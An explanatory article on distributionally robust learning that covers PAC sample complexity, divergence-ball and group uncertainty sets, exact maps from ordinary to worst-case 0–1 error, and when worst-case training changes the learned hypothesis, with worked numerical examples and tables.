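# Learning hypotheses with small error on every distribution in a family

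## What does it mean for a hypothesis to be accurate on a whole family of distributions?

Distributionally robust learning, a field between statistical learning theory and optimisation, studies how to learn from examples a prediction rule whose error stays small on every probability distribution in a stated family. Ordinary learning theory assumes that the rule will be used on cases from the same source as the training examples. This assumption often fails in practice, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner or when a classifier built from one country's records is used in another. In the robust approach, the user specifies a set of plausible test distributions and judges each rule by its highest error on any of them, without trying to predict which change will occur.

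### The guarantee for a single distribution

A data distribution P is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) give the example of medical images, where x is an image and y is 1 if the image shows a certain abnormality and 0 otherwise. A hypothesis h is a rule that gives a label to every input. A loss measures how badly h does on one pair; the 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The standard risk of h is its expected loss on P. Under the 0–1 loss, this is the probability of a wrong label, written err(h, P).

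The learner does not know P, but receives n independent examples from it and outputs a hypothesis. Theorists compare this hypothesis with the members of a hypothesis class, such as all linear rules or all neural networks of one architecture. The most common method is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the member of the class with the smallest average loss on the training sample.

The number of examples this takes depends on how rich the class is, which is usually measured by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension d. This is the largest number of points that the class can label in all 2ᵈ possible ways. Rules on a line that output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Linear rules on m features have VC dimension m + 1. *Noise in Classification* (2020)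 explains that d matters because, with far fewer than d examples, two hypotheses can agree on the whole training set and still have very different true errors.

The standard promise goes by the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the error must be within a tolerance ε of a target. In the realizable setting some hypothesis in the class makes no error at all, so the target is zero. The agnostic setting drops that assumption, and the target becomes the error of the best hypothesis in the class. Up to constant factors, the best possible learner needs this many examples:

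- realizable: (d + log(1/δ)) / ε
- agnostic: (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

People usually shorten these to d/ε and d/ε². With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the full expressions come to about 1,300 and 130,000, ignoring constants. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) settled the realizable bound by removing a logarithmic factor that had separated the upper and lower bounds for decades. Hanneke's learner outputs a majority vote over many hypotheses. It is called improper because the vote need not belong to the class, whereas a proper learner must output a member of the class. In the agnostic case, plain empirical risk minimisation is already optimal, as Zou (2026) notes in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*.

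The number of examples needed grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε² when a perfect hypothesis exists, because the learner can then rule out any candidate that makes a single mistake. A candidate with 1% error has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 0.7%, of making no mistakes on 500 examples. Without a perfect hypothesis, the learner may have to distinguish an error of 30% from one of 31%, and it takes about 2,100 examples for the random fluctuation in a measured error rate to shrink to even one percentage point.

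This guarantee already holds "for every distribution", but that phrase can mislead. It means that the learner succeeds whatever P is, provided that the training examples and the test cases both come from P. The guarantee does not apply if P changes between training and testing.

### The worst case over a family

To cover such a change, the theory attaches to each P an uncertainty set U(P), the family of test distributions that might replace it. The worst-case risk of a hypothesis is

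R(h) = sup { err(h, Q) : Q in U(P) },

where "sup", the supremum, is the smallest number that none of these errors exceeds. For other losses, expected loss takes the place of err. If U(P) contains only P, the worst-case risk is the standard risk again. Adding distributions to the set can raise the worst-case risk and can never lower it.

The definition describes a game with a fixed order of play:

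1. The user fixes the family.
2. The learner sees training examples and outputs one hypothesis.
3. An adversary, who knows that hypothesis, picks a distribution Q from the family.
4. Test points come at random from Q.

The adversary is a way to state a guarantee, and no real opponent need exist. Because the adversary chooses a distribution Q from the family after the learner has chosen a hypothesis, the learner cannot fit the hypothesis to Q and needs one that works for the whole family. The adversary chooses only the distribution, and the test points are then drawn from it at random. If the adversary could choose the test point, any hypothesis that was wrong on even one point would have an error of 100%.

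This criterion descends from the maximin rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed ranking decisions by their worst outcomes. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces the version with distributions to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's uncertainty set contained every distribution with that mean and variance. Because very different distributions can share these two moments, such a set keeps implausible members no matter how much data the user has. This is one reason later work turned to neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, which the user can shrink.

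### Reweighted data, listed distributions, moved inputs

One kind of family keeps the same cases and changes how often each occurs. Let r be the ratio of a case's density under Q to its density under P, so that a case with r = 3 occurs three times as often under Q. An f-divergence is the average of f(r) under P, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The uncertainty set is then the ball of all Q whose divergence from P is at most a radius ρ. A simpler way to limit reweighting is to cap r at 1/α. The set then consists of all subpopulations, named or not, that make up at least a fraction α of the data. The worst-case risk over this set is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the mean loss on the fraction α of the data with the highest loss.

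Many results on reweighting concern the Cressie–Read family of f-divergences, which has an order k and uses the function

fₖ(t) = (tᵏ − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

At k = 2 this is (t − 1)²/2, the chi-square divergence, and as k approaches 1 it becomes t log t − t + 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Some definitions of chi-square, including the one in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), leave out the half, so the same ball has twice the radius. The order k determines how heavily a large ratio counts. Suppose a group grows from 5% of the training data to 50% of the test data, while nothing changes within the groups. Its ratio is 10, and the ratio for everyone else is about 0.53. The chi-square divergence of this shift is about 2.13 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence about 0.83, so a ball of radius 1 excludes the shift at k = 2 and includes it at k near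 1. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) note in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that, at a fixed radius, the set grows as k falls towards 1. In the limit of infinite k, the divergence becomes a hard cap on the ratio, which gives CVaR.

A family can also be a finite list of distributions D₁, …, D_K, for example one for each of K hospitals or patient groups. The worst-case risk is then the largest of the K errors. In multi-distribution learning, which Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) study in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, the learner can choose how many examples to draw from each distribution. In other work, the list comes from splitting one data set into groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) sorted bird photographs into four groups by type of bird and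 type of background; only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds on land. Their uncertainty set also contained every mixture of the groups, but this does not change the worst-case risk, because the error on a mixture is a weighted average of the group errors and cannot exceed the largest of them.

The adversary moves the inputs in the remaining kind of family. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, gives each input x a set of permitted replacements, such as all images that differ from x by at most a small amount in each pixel. A case counts as an error if any permitted replacement receives a wrong label. Another version, the Wasserstein ball, limits the average movement instead. The Wasserstein distance from P to Q is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn P into Q. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024),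 in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, compare this to shifting a pile of sand. Because only the average is limited, the adversary may move a few inputs a long way and leave the rest alone.

A hypothesis with no error on P also has no error on any reweighting of P, because reweighting cannot give positive probability to a case that has probability zero under P. This guarantee does not extend to moving, which can produce inputs that P never yields, and the hypothesis may mislabel all of them.

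A family can also combine these kinds. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) puts a ball of distributions around each listed group, which allows for changes in the mix of groups and within each group.

### Two hypotheses and two groups

The choice of risk can reverse the ranking of two hypotheses. For example, a learner must choose between hypotheses A and B for a population with two groups, which make up 95% and 5% of it.

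| | Error on the 95% group | Error on the 5% group | Standard risk | Worst-case risk over the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 2.95% | 40% |
| B | 4% | 10% | 4.3% | 10% |

The standard risk of A is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%, and that of B is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 10% = 4.3%. Choosing B over A therefore adds 1.35 percentage points of error if the population stays as it is, but it lowers the worst-case error over the two groups from 40% to 10%.

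B can have the lower error even if the adversary does not choose the most extreme distribution. If the small group has share q in the test data, A errs on 1 + 39q per cent of cases and B on 4 + 6q per cent. These error rates are equal at q = 1/11, or about 9%, and B's is lower for any larger q. A user who expects the small group to grow from 5% to 8% should still choose A, but would have a reason to choose B if they thought it might reach 15%.

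The ranking also depends on the family of distributions, so calling a hypothesis "robust" means little without specifying the family. Suppose the adversary may pick any subpopulation that makes up at least 5% of the whole, instead of one of the two groups. It can then pick a 5% that contains all of a hypothesis's errors. The worst-case error becomes 2.95/5 = 59% for A and 4.3/5 = 86% for B, so A is ahead again.

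Gaps like the one between A's two error rates occur in trained models. A standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained had an average accuracy of 97.3% on the bird photographs, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

### A small worst-case error and a small excess

A theorem about worst-case learning can promise either of two things. An absolute guarantee bounds the worst-case error itself: R(h) ≤ ε for the hypothesis h that the learner outputs. An excess guarantee bounds the distance from the best that the class can do: R(h) ≤ R* + ε, where R* is the smallest worst-case risk of any hypothesis in the class. The difference R(h) − R* is the excess worst-case risk. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, prove the absolute kind in the realizable setting and the excess kind in the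 agnostic one. (A third promise, small regret, compares the hypothesis on each distribution with the best one for that distribution.)

If R* is zero, the two guarantees are the same. For a reweighting family, R* is zero whenever some hypothesis in the class has zero error on P. The condition is stronger for a finite list of K distributions, where a single hypothesis must have zero error on all of them, which is how Haghtalab and colleagues define the realizable case. When inputs can be moved, a single hypothesis must stay correct under every permitted move.

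If R* is large, an excess guarantee can hold and still be of little use. In the example above, a class that contains only A and B has R* = 10%. A learner that satisfies an excess guarantee with ε = 2% must output B, but no amount of data will bring the worst-case error down to 5%.

A much worse case arises when two hospitals see the same scans but follow opposite conventions, so that every scan one records as abnormal the other records as normal. Any hypothesis is wrong at one hospital exactly where it is right at the other, so its two error rates add up to 100% and the larger is at least 50%. If the class contains a hypothesis that splits its errors evenly, R* is 50%, and an excess guarantee with ε = 1% permits an error of 51%, about the same as random guessing. Yet a learner who knew which hospital would supply the test cases might make no errors. A richer class of hypotheses would not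 bring R* below 50% unless the input recorded where the scan came from.

Reweighting can also make the excess guarantee vacuous. Suppose every hypothesis in the class errs on at least 5% of the data, and the adversary can choose any subpopulation that makes up at least 5% of it. For each hypothesis, the adversary can then choose a subpopulation consisting entirely of that hypothesis's errors, so every worst-case risk is 100% and every excess is zero. Any hypothesis in the class satisfies the guarantee, even one chosen without looking at any examples. To interpret a bound on excess worst-case risk, a reader therefore also needs to know R*, or at least have some reason to think it is small.

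### Shifted tests and corrupted training data

In all of this, the training data are uncorrupted and the change comes after training. The older field of robust statistics deals with the reverse case, in which part of the training data has been corrupted and the learner wants to do well on the clean distribution. The terms are easy to confuse because, according to Kuhn and colleagues, Peter Huber coined "distributional robustness" for methods that cope with outliers. Machine learning researchers distinguish similarly between evasion attacks, which alter inputs after training, and poisoning attacks, which alter the data before training (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

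Blanchet and colleagues distinguish test shift from corruption by whether the adversary moves after or before the learner. Under a test shift, the adversary moves second, so the learner takes a pessimistic approach and prepares for the worst distribution in a neighbourhood of the data. Under corruption, the adversary has already moved, and the learner can try to undo the damage. An optimistic way to do this is to look for a nearby distribution, a plausible clean version of the data, on which some hypothesis has a low loss. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) describes worst-case training as emphasising examples with a large loss, and robust statistics as trying to remove or suppress them.

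A method built for one problem can therefore do harm in the other. If ten of 1,000 training examples are mislabelled, a hypothesis that predicts every true label will appear to make ten errors, an average of 1%. On the worst 5% of the sample, which is fifty examples, its apparent error is 10/50 = 20%. Minimising CVaR at that level strongly favours fitting the ten wrong labels.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, warn of this sensitivity and treat the two problems separately, with corruption as a difference between the clean distribution and the training sample, and shift as a difference between the clean distribution and the test distribution. For a class of linear models with a Wasserstein uncertainty set, they give an efficient method that estimates the worst-case objective with error on the order of the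 square root of the corrupted fraction. Most sample-size theorems for worst-case learning do not cover both problems. Those of Aigner-Horev and colleagues, for example, assume that every training example is drawn from P.

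## How large a test error can a small training error become?

If the adversary may reweight the data and the loss is the 0–1 loss, the worst-case error has an exact formula. It depends only on the uncertainty set and the hypothesis's ordinary error p on the training distribution, not on which cases the hypothesis gets wrong or how rich the hypothesis class is. This section calls p the training error, although that term often means the error on the sample. For a chi-square ball of radius 0.5, every hypothesis with p = 1% has a worst-case error of about 11%.

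### Why two weights are enough

Let the error region A be the set of pairs (x, y) that the hypothesis mislabels, so P(A) = p. The adversary gives each pair a weight r, the density ratio defined earlier. Under P, the weights must average 1 and f(r) must average at most ρ. The test error q is p times the average weight inside A.

The adversary loses nothing by using one weight on the error region A and another everywhere else. Replacing every weight inside A by the average over A, and every weight outside A by the average outside, keeps the overall average at 1. It also leaves q unchanged, because q depends only on the average weight inside A. The average of f(r) cannot rise, because a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function (Jensen's inequality).

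For example, let half of A have weight 15 and the other half weight 5. The chi-square function (r − 1)²/2 equals 98 on one half and 8 on the other, an average of 53. A uniform weight of 10 produces the same test error with an average of only 40.5, so the adversary can raise the weight above 10.

With two weights, the test error q fixes both of them: q/p on the error region and (1 − q)/(1 − p) elsewhere. The constraint becomes

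p·f(q/p) + (1 − p)·f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ.

The left-hand side is the divergence between a coin flip with probability q of heads and one with probability p. The worst-case error is the largest q, up to 1, that satisfies the inequality. Aigner-Horev and colleagues give this proof and trace the result to earlier work on chance constraints, which are requirements that a design may violate only with a small probability.

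The same reduction works for other events. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) apply it in *Robust Validation* to prediction sets, which give several candidate labels for an input and should contain the true one with, say, 95% probability. Here the event is that the set misses the true label. They note that binary search finds the answer quickly even when no closed formula exists.

The argument relies on the 0–1 loss, under which all mistakes are equally bad. Under squared loss, the adversary would put more weight on larger mistakes. The argument also assumes that the adversary can reweight each case separately. An adversary who can only reweight whole groups cannot single out the mistakes within a group, so the location of the mistakes matters again, as it did for hypotheses A and B in the two-group example.

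### The map for each uncertainty set

**Subpopulations of share at least α.** No weight may exceed 1/α, so the error region can grow by at most that factor:

q = min(1, p/α).

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) states this formula for deterministic classifiers. The earlier figures of 59% and 86% for hypotheses A and B came from the formula.

**Chi-square ball.** With f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, the divergence between the two coins simplifies to (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). Setting this equal to ρ and solving for q gives

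q = p + √(2ρp(1 − p)),

until q reaches 1 at p = 1/(1 + 2ρ). For small p the square root dominates, and q is close to √(2ρp).

**Cressie–Read ball of order k > 1.** The worst-case error below 1 solves

qᵏ/pᵏ⁻¹ + (1 − q)ᵏ/(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ = 1 + k(k − 1)ρ.

There is no simple solution for general k, but dropping the second term on the left, which is never negative, gives a bound that holds for every p:

q ≤ (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · p^(1−1/k).

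For small p the dropped term is close to 1, so q is close to (k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · p^(1−1/k). The exponent 1 − 1/k is 1/2 for chi-square (k = 2) and 3/4 for k = 4. As k grows, it approaches 1, the exponent in the proportional map for subpopulations.

**Kullback–Leibler ball.** The equation is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ρ,

with natural logarithms. As p tends to zero with ρ fixed, q approaches ρ/log(1/p), a limit that Aigner-Horev and colleagues derive. No power of p falls this slowly.

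The limiting formula approximates the actual values poorly. For p = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.5, it gives 3.6%, while the exact equation gives 5.1%. The formula keeps only the term q log(1/p), which is about 0.70 at the exact solution. The omitted terms add up to about −0.20 and shrink very slowly as p falls.

The table below uses ρ = 0.5 for the three divergence balls. Duchi and Namkoong used this radius in one of their simulations, and *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) uses it in experiments with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The subpopulation column uses α = 10%, which roughly matches the chi-square ball at p = 1%.

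| Ordinary error p | Subpopulations of at least 10% | Order k = 4 | Chi-square (k = 2) | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 28.5% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 16.8% | 26.8% | 37.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 5.0% | 10.9% | 22.2% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.88% | 3.3% | 12.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.16% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.10% | 5.1% |

The subpopulation and chi-square columns are nearly equal at p = 1%, but at one in a million the chi-square figure is 100 times larger. Two uncertainty sets matched at one error level can therefore differ greatly at another.

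To see how large a radius of 0.5 is, suppose that one measurement in the data has a normal distribution, and that the whole distribution shifts by m standard deviations between training and testing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of this shift is m²/2, so the radius allows a shift of one standard deviation. The chi-square divergence is (exp(m²) − 1)/2, so the radius allows a shift of about 0.83 standard deviations. These are large shifts for most purposes.

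If a hypothesis errs exactly when the measurement is in its top 1%, shifting the measurement's distribution by one standard deviation raises the error to 9.2%. The worst case in the Kullback–Leibler ball is 22.2%. This is larger than the error from the shift because the worst-case distribution uses none of the allowed divergence to change the frequencies of correctly labelled cases relative to one another.

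### Why rare errors grow the most

In the chi-square column, an error of 10% grows by a factor of 4, an error of 1% by a factor of 11, and an error of one in a million by a factor of about 1,000. For Kullback–Leibler, an error of one in a million grows by a factor of about 50,000.

This happens because a divergence is an average under P, so a large weight on a region that is rare in training adds little to it. For order k, the constraint is equivalent to requiring that the average of rᵏ be at most 1 + k(k − 1)ρ. A region of probability p with weight r contributes p·rᵏ to this average. If the region becomes 16 times rarer, the adversary can give it about 4 times the weight when k = 2, and about twice the weight when k = 4. The region's test probability p·r therefore falls by a factor of only about 4 when k = 2 and 8 when k = 4, instead of 16.

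A Kullback–Leibler ball limits the divergence between the test and training distributions. Raising a region's probability from p in training to q = pr at test time contributes p·r·log r, or q log(q/p), to that divergence. For a fixed q, this contribution grows only logarithmically in 1/p as the region becomes rarer in training. A cap on the weights, by contrast, sets the same maximum weight for common and rare regions.

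Researchers who study rare failures met this problem before learning theorists did. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, observed that the standard bound based on Kullback–Leibler divergence is not useful for rare events. They replaced it with an inequality based on the Rényi divergence, a logarithmic rescaling of the order-k divergence. Written in terms of p and q, their inequality is the power-law bound given above for order k.

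Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain the difference in terms of moments. A Kullback–Leibler limit controls only the mean of log r under the test distribution, so a small part of the data can still have very large weights. Bounds on rare events also require control of the higher moments. One of their examples uses 124 failure times of lithium-ion batteries, very few of which are early failures. Such data give little information about the tails, so a user has few grounds for ruling out a large weight there.

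The slope of the map determines how much a small reduction in p lowers the worst-case error. For chi-square with ρ = 0.5, the slope is about 2.3 at p = 10%, 5.9 at p = 1% and 51 at p = 0.01%. Lowering a hypothesis's ordinary error from 1% to 0.9% thus lowers its worst-case error by about 0.6 percentage points. Similarly, an uncertainty of 0.1 points in an estimate of p near 1% becomes an uncertainty of about 0.6 points in the worst-case error, so robust guarantees can require larger samples.

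### The same maps in reverse

A user often starts with the worst-case error they can tolerate. Inverting the maps gives the ordinary error that the hypothesis must reach, which the next table lists for the same uncertainty sets.

| Tolerated worst-case error | Subpopulations of at least 10% | Order k = 4 | Chi-square | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.5% | 0.85% | 0.026% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.23% | 0.00009% |
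| 1% | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.0098% | 7 × 10⁻²³ % |

When the errors are small, halving the worst-case error requires halving the training error p for subpopulations, dividing p by about 4 for the chi-square ball, and roughly squaring p for the Kullback–Leibler ball. A worst-case error of 1% over this last ball would require a training error of about 10⁻²⁴, and nobody could collect enough data to verify an error that small.

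The chi-square column also applies to the prediction sets of Cauchois and colleagues. To keep 95% coverage under every shift in the ball, the sets can miss the true label in at most 0.23% of cases on the original distribution. The user must therefore calibrate them to about 99.8% coverage, which will usually make them larger.

The user can also fix p and the tolerated error ε and solve for the permitted shift. For chi-square this is

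ρ = (ε − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), for ε between p and 1.

A hypothesis with training error p = 1% has test error below 10% for radii up to about 0.41, and below 5% for radii up to about 0.08. If p is 0.1%, the test error stays below 10% for radii up to about 4.9.

The same formula helps to judge whether a radius is realistic. Cauchois and colleagues note that error rates rose by 50–100% when other researchers rebuilt the test sets of two standard image benchmarks following the original procedure. If an error of 5% doubles to 10%, the smallest chi-square ball that could account for the increase has a radius of 0.026. This is a lower bound on the actual shift, which may also have changed things that did not affect the error or added inputs that no reweighting could produce. Even so, the calculation suggests that a radius of 0.5 protects against much larger error increases than these.

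Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, worked backwards from an allowed test error to a training error in control engineering, where a design may violate a safety constraint only with a small probability. They compared several distance measures on one set of 25 normal distributions with different means and spreads. For each measure, they found the centre that gave the smallest ball containing all 25, then computed how often a design could fail under the central distribution if it had to fail at most 1% of the time under every distribution in the ball.

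With a cap on the density ratio, the design could fail 0.49% of the time under the central distribution. The figure was 0.03% with chi-square and zero with the Kullback–Leibler, Hellinger and total variation distances. It was zero for total variation because the ball had a radius of 0.24, which lets the adversary add up to 24 percentage points to the probability of a failure, however rare, so the design cannot meet a 1% target. For Kullback–Leibler, the equation above allows a positive failure rate at the radius used, 0.19, but it is only about two in 100 billion.

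Heinlein and colleagues conclude that a cap suits applications with low tolerated risk, because it lowers the permitted failure rate by the same factor at every level. In their example, the other measures were less strict for tolerated risks above about 40%.

However, no finite cap allows a normal curve to move sideways while keeping its width, because even a small shift makes the density ratio unbounded in one tail. Heinlein and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a central distribution with a standard deviation of 2.03, when none of the 25 exceeded 2. An engineer who simulates the uncertainty can make this choice, but a learner usually has to accept whatever distribution the data came from. Birrell and colleagues call the restriction to bounded ratios untenable in many cases. In the battery example, it would prevent a user from testing a model in which the probability of failure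 falls more slowly towards time zero than in the fitted one.

A cap therefore suits a user who is worried about subpopulations already present in the data, since every such subpopulation satisfies some cap. For a drifting measurement, an order such as k = 2 or k = 4 includes at least moderate shifts of a normal curve and still gives usable figures for rare errors. The Kullback–Leibler ball gives usable figures only if the tolerated error is fairly high or the radius is small.

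### Errors on inputs that never occur in training

All the maps send p = 0 to q = 0, whatever the radius, since reweighting cannot introduce new cases.

This is reassuring if the test data are a reweighting of the training distribution, but it does not cover new kinds of input. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on scans from one machine and then buys another whose images look different. The classifier might mislabel every image from the new machine without affecting p, so its worst-case error over a reweighting ball could still be zero.

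The allowed error also depends too much on whether an event is very rare or impossible. If one scan in a million already came from the new machine and the classifier mislabelled all of them, the Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5 would allow an error of 5.1%, compared with 0% if no scans came from that machine. A sample of a few thousand scans would almost certainly look the same in both cases, so the user could not tell which guarantee applied.

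A related problem arises when the user estimates the worst-case error by reweighting the sample. If the error region has probability p = 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing no points from it. The hypothesis then makes no errors on the sample, so every reweighting also gives an error of zero, even though the true worst-case error is 3.3% for chi-square and 12.7% for Kullback–Leibler. The map is still correct in this case, and more data from P will eventually correct the estimate, but no amount of data from P will reveal an error on inputs that P never produces.

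### Errors so common that the worst case is 100%

At the other end, the adversary may be able to put all the test probability on the error region. This requires a weight of 1/p inside the region and 0 outside. Substituting these weights into the constraint gives the ordinary error at which the worst case reaches 1:

| Uncertainty set | Worst case is 100% once p reaches | Value at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
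| Subpopulations of share at least α | α | (depends on α) |
| Chi-square | 1/(1 + 2ρ) | 50% |
| Order k | (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(−1/(k−1)) | 52% for k = 4 |
| Kullback–Leibler | exp(−ρ) | 61% |

At this radius, the worst-case test error reaches 100% at a smaller training error p for the chi-square ball than for the Kullback–Leibler ball, although the chi-square ball increases rare errors much less. At p = 50%, the worst case is 100% for chi-square and about 95% for Kullback–Leibler. A smaller order k therefore reliably gives a more powerful adversary when errors are rare, but not always when they are common. At the larger radius ρ = 5, the order is reversed, and the worst case reaches 100% at p ≈ 0.7% for Kullback–Leibler and only at p ≈ 9% for chi-square.

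Hu and colleagues prove that the worst-case error strictly increases with p below the threshold. Above the threshold, it stays constant as p grows and the bound guarantees nothing, as in the earlier example where every hypothesis had a worst-case risk of 100%.

Label noise can make this unavoidable. In one of their simulations, Duchi and Namkoong generated labels from a linear rule and then flipped each with probability 10%. The rule itself therefore has p = 10%, and no hypothesis can do better. Under the 0–1 loss, a chi-square ball of radius 0.5 gives the rule a worst-case error of 40%, because the adversary can reweight pairs of inputs and labels to make flipped labels more common. At a radius of 4.5 the threshold is exactly 10%, so every hypothesis has a worst-case error of 100%. An informative guarantee requires a smaller radius, or an uncertainty set that does not let the adversary give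 extra weight to the flipped labels.

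## When does training for the worst case change the hypothesis that is learned?

Training for the worst case almost never changes the learned hypothesis when the loss is 0–1 and the family is a reweighting ball. Hu and colleagues proved that, for any hypothesis class and radius, the hypothesis with the smallest ordinary error also has the smallest worst-case error, so minimising the worst-case error gains nothing over minimising the average. The learned hypothesis can change if the adversary must reweight all examples in a group by the same factor, if the loss takes more than two values, or if the learner may randomise.

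### The equivalence for the 0–1 loss

The theorem follows from the map in the previous section. Under this map, the worst-case error increases strictly with the ordinary error p until the worst-case error reaches 100%, so the map preserves the ranking of hypotheses. The same argument holds on a sample, with fractions of examples in place of probabilities. Tuning a setting such as the regularisation strength by the worst-case 0–1 error on held-out data therefore gives the same value as tuning it by the average error.

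The exception is saturation, where every hypothesis in the class has a worst-case error of 100%. They all tie, so a learner that minimizes only the worst-case error may return any of them. Ordinary training, which picks the hypothesis with the smallest average error, then does as well in the worst case as any other method. The condition that rules out such ties for CVaR, given in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, is that some hypothesis in the class has an error below α.

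*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends the equivalence beyond worst-case risks. The 0–1 loss of a hypothesis is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so any summary of its distribution is a function of p. If that function never decreases as p grows, minimising the average loss, which is p, also minimises the summary. This holds for quantiles of the loss and for the tilted risk, (1/γ) log E[exp(γ·loss)] with γ > 0, which gives large losses exponentially more influence. It does not hold for the variance, p(1 − p), which is the same for an error of 5% and an error of 95%, so a learner who minimised it could end up with a hypothesis that is nearly always wrong.

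The equivalence does not hold for randomised predictions. Suppose five classifiers each have an error of 10%, and no case is misclassified by more than one of them. Each classifier alone has a CVaR of 100% at level 10%, because the adversary can select exactly its errors. If the system instead picks one of the five uniformly at random for every prediction, each case is misclassified with probability at most 20%, so no subpopulation can have an expected error above 20%. The average error is still 10%. This bound holds because the adversary must choose the distribution before the classifier is picked.

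*Boosted CVaR Classification* proves that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error, and gives a method for training randomised classifiers. The method repeatedly raises the weights of examples that earlier classifiers got wrong and trains another classifier on the reweighted data. It then sets the probability of picking each classifier so as to minimise CVaR on validation data. People may be able to exploit the randomness, for example by resubmitting a credit card application until the system approves it.

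### Groups and latent categories

In the two-group example, hypothesis A has lower ordinary error than B but higher error on the worse group. The theorem does not apply here because, with a list of groups, the effect of an error depends on which group it is in. In a divergence ball, error regions of the same probability lead to the same worst-case error. With a list, choosing the 5% group multiplies the weight of every error in that group by 20 and removes every error outside it. A's errors in the small group make up 2% of the population and B's make up 0.5%, so their worst-group errors are 40% and 10%.

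Hu and colleagues proposed to build this asymmetry into the uncertainty set. The user sorts the training data into "latent categories", such as class labels or the times and places of collection. The adversary may change how common each category is, within a divergence ball, but must leave the data within each category alone. For the chi-square divergence and a radius that is not too large, the worst-case error is

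R + √(2ρ) · S,

where R is the ordinary error and S is the standard deviation of the error rates across categories, weighted by their shares. (Hu and colleagues leave the half out of the chi-square function, so their version has √ρ.)

For the two groups, S is 8.5 percentage points for A and 1.3 for B. B has the lower worst-case error once ρ exceeds about 0.018. At that radius, the adversary can raise the small group's share from 5% to 9%, the crossing point found earlier.

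If every case were its own category, S would equal √(p(1 − p)). The formula would then become the chi-square map, which depends only on p, and the equivalence would hold again. Categories therefore help only if they are coarse enough to group correct and incorrect predictions together. The user has to supply these categories.

Hu and colleagues compared three ways of training linear classifiers on eight data sets: ordinary training, worst-case training over the full ball, and worst-case training over categories. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a radius of 0.5. Each cell below lists the error in per cent for the three methods, in that order.

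| Data set and categories | Ordinary error | Worst-case error over the categories |
|---|---|---|
| blood, class labels | 22.4 / 26.7 / 33.4 | 62.3 / 53.5 / 36.7 |
| adult, class labels | 15.3 / 15.4 / 18.7 | 30.4 / 30.4 / 19.1 |
| satimage, class labels | 25.2 / 30.8 / 32.2 | 39.5 / 47.9 / 39.6 |
| satimage, sub-categories | 36.4 / 44.2 / 40.7 | 62.1 / 66.2 / 50.5 |

Training over categories usually lowered the worst-case error over those categories but raised the ordinary error. It made no difference on the satimage data when the categories were class labels.

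On every data set, training over the full ball gave a higher mean ordinary error than ordinary training did. By the equivalence, its worst-case error over the full ball was also higher. On the blood data, the ordinary errors were 22.4% for ordinary training and 26.7% for training over the full ball, which correspond to worst-case errors of about 69% and 75%. Training over the full ball was meant to control the worst-case error, but did worse on it because it minimised the worst case of the cross-entropy instead of the 0–1 loss.

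### Losses that take many values

With a real-valued loss, two hypotheses can have similar average losses but very different tails. Suppose hypothesis C has a loss of 0.1 on nine of ten data points and 2.0 on the tenth, while hypothesis D has a loss of 0.3 on all ten.

| | Average loss | Mean loss on the worst half | Mean loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.29 | 0.48 | 2.0 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

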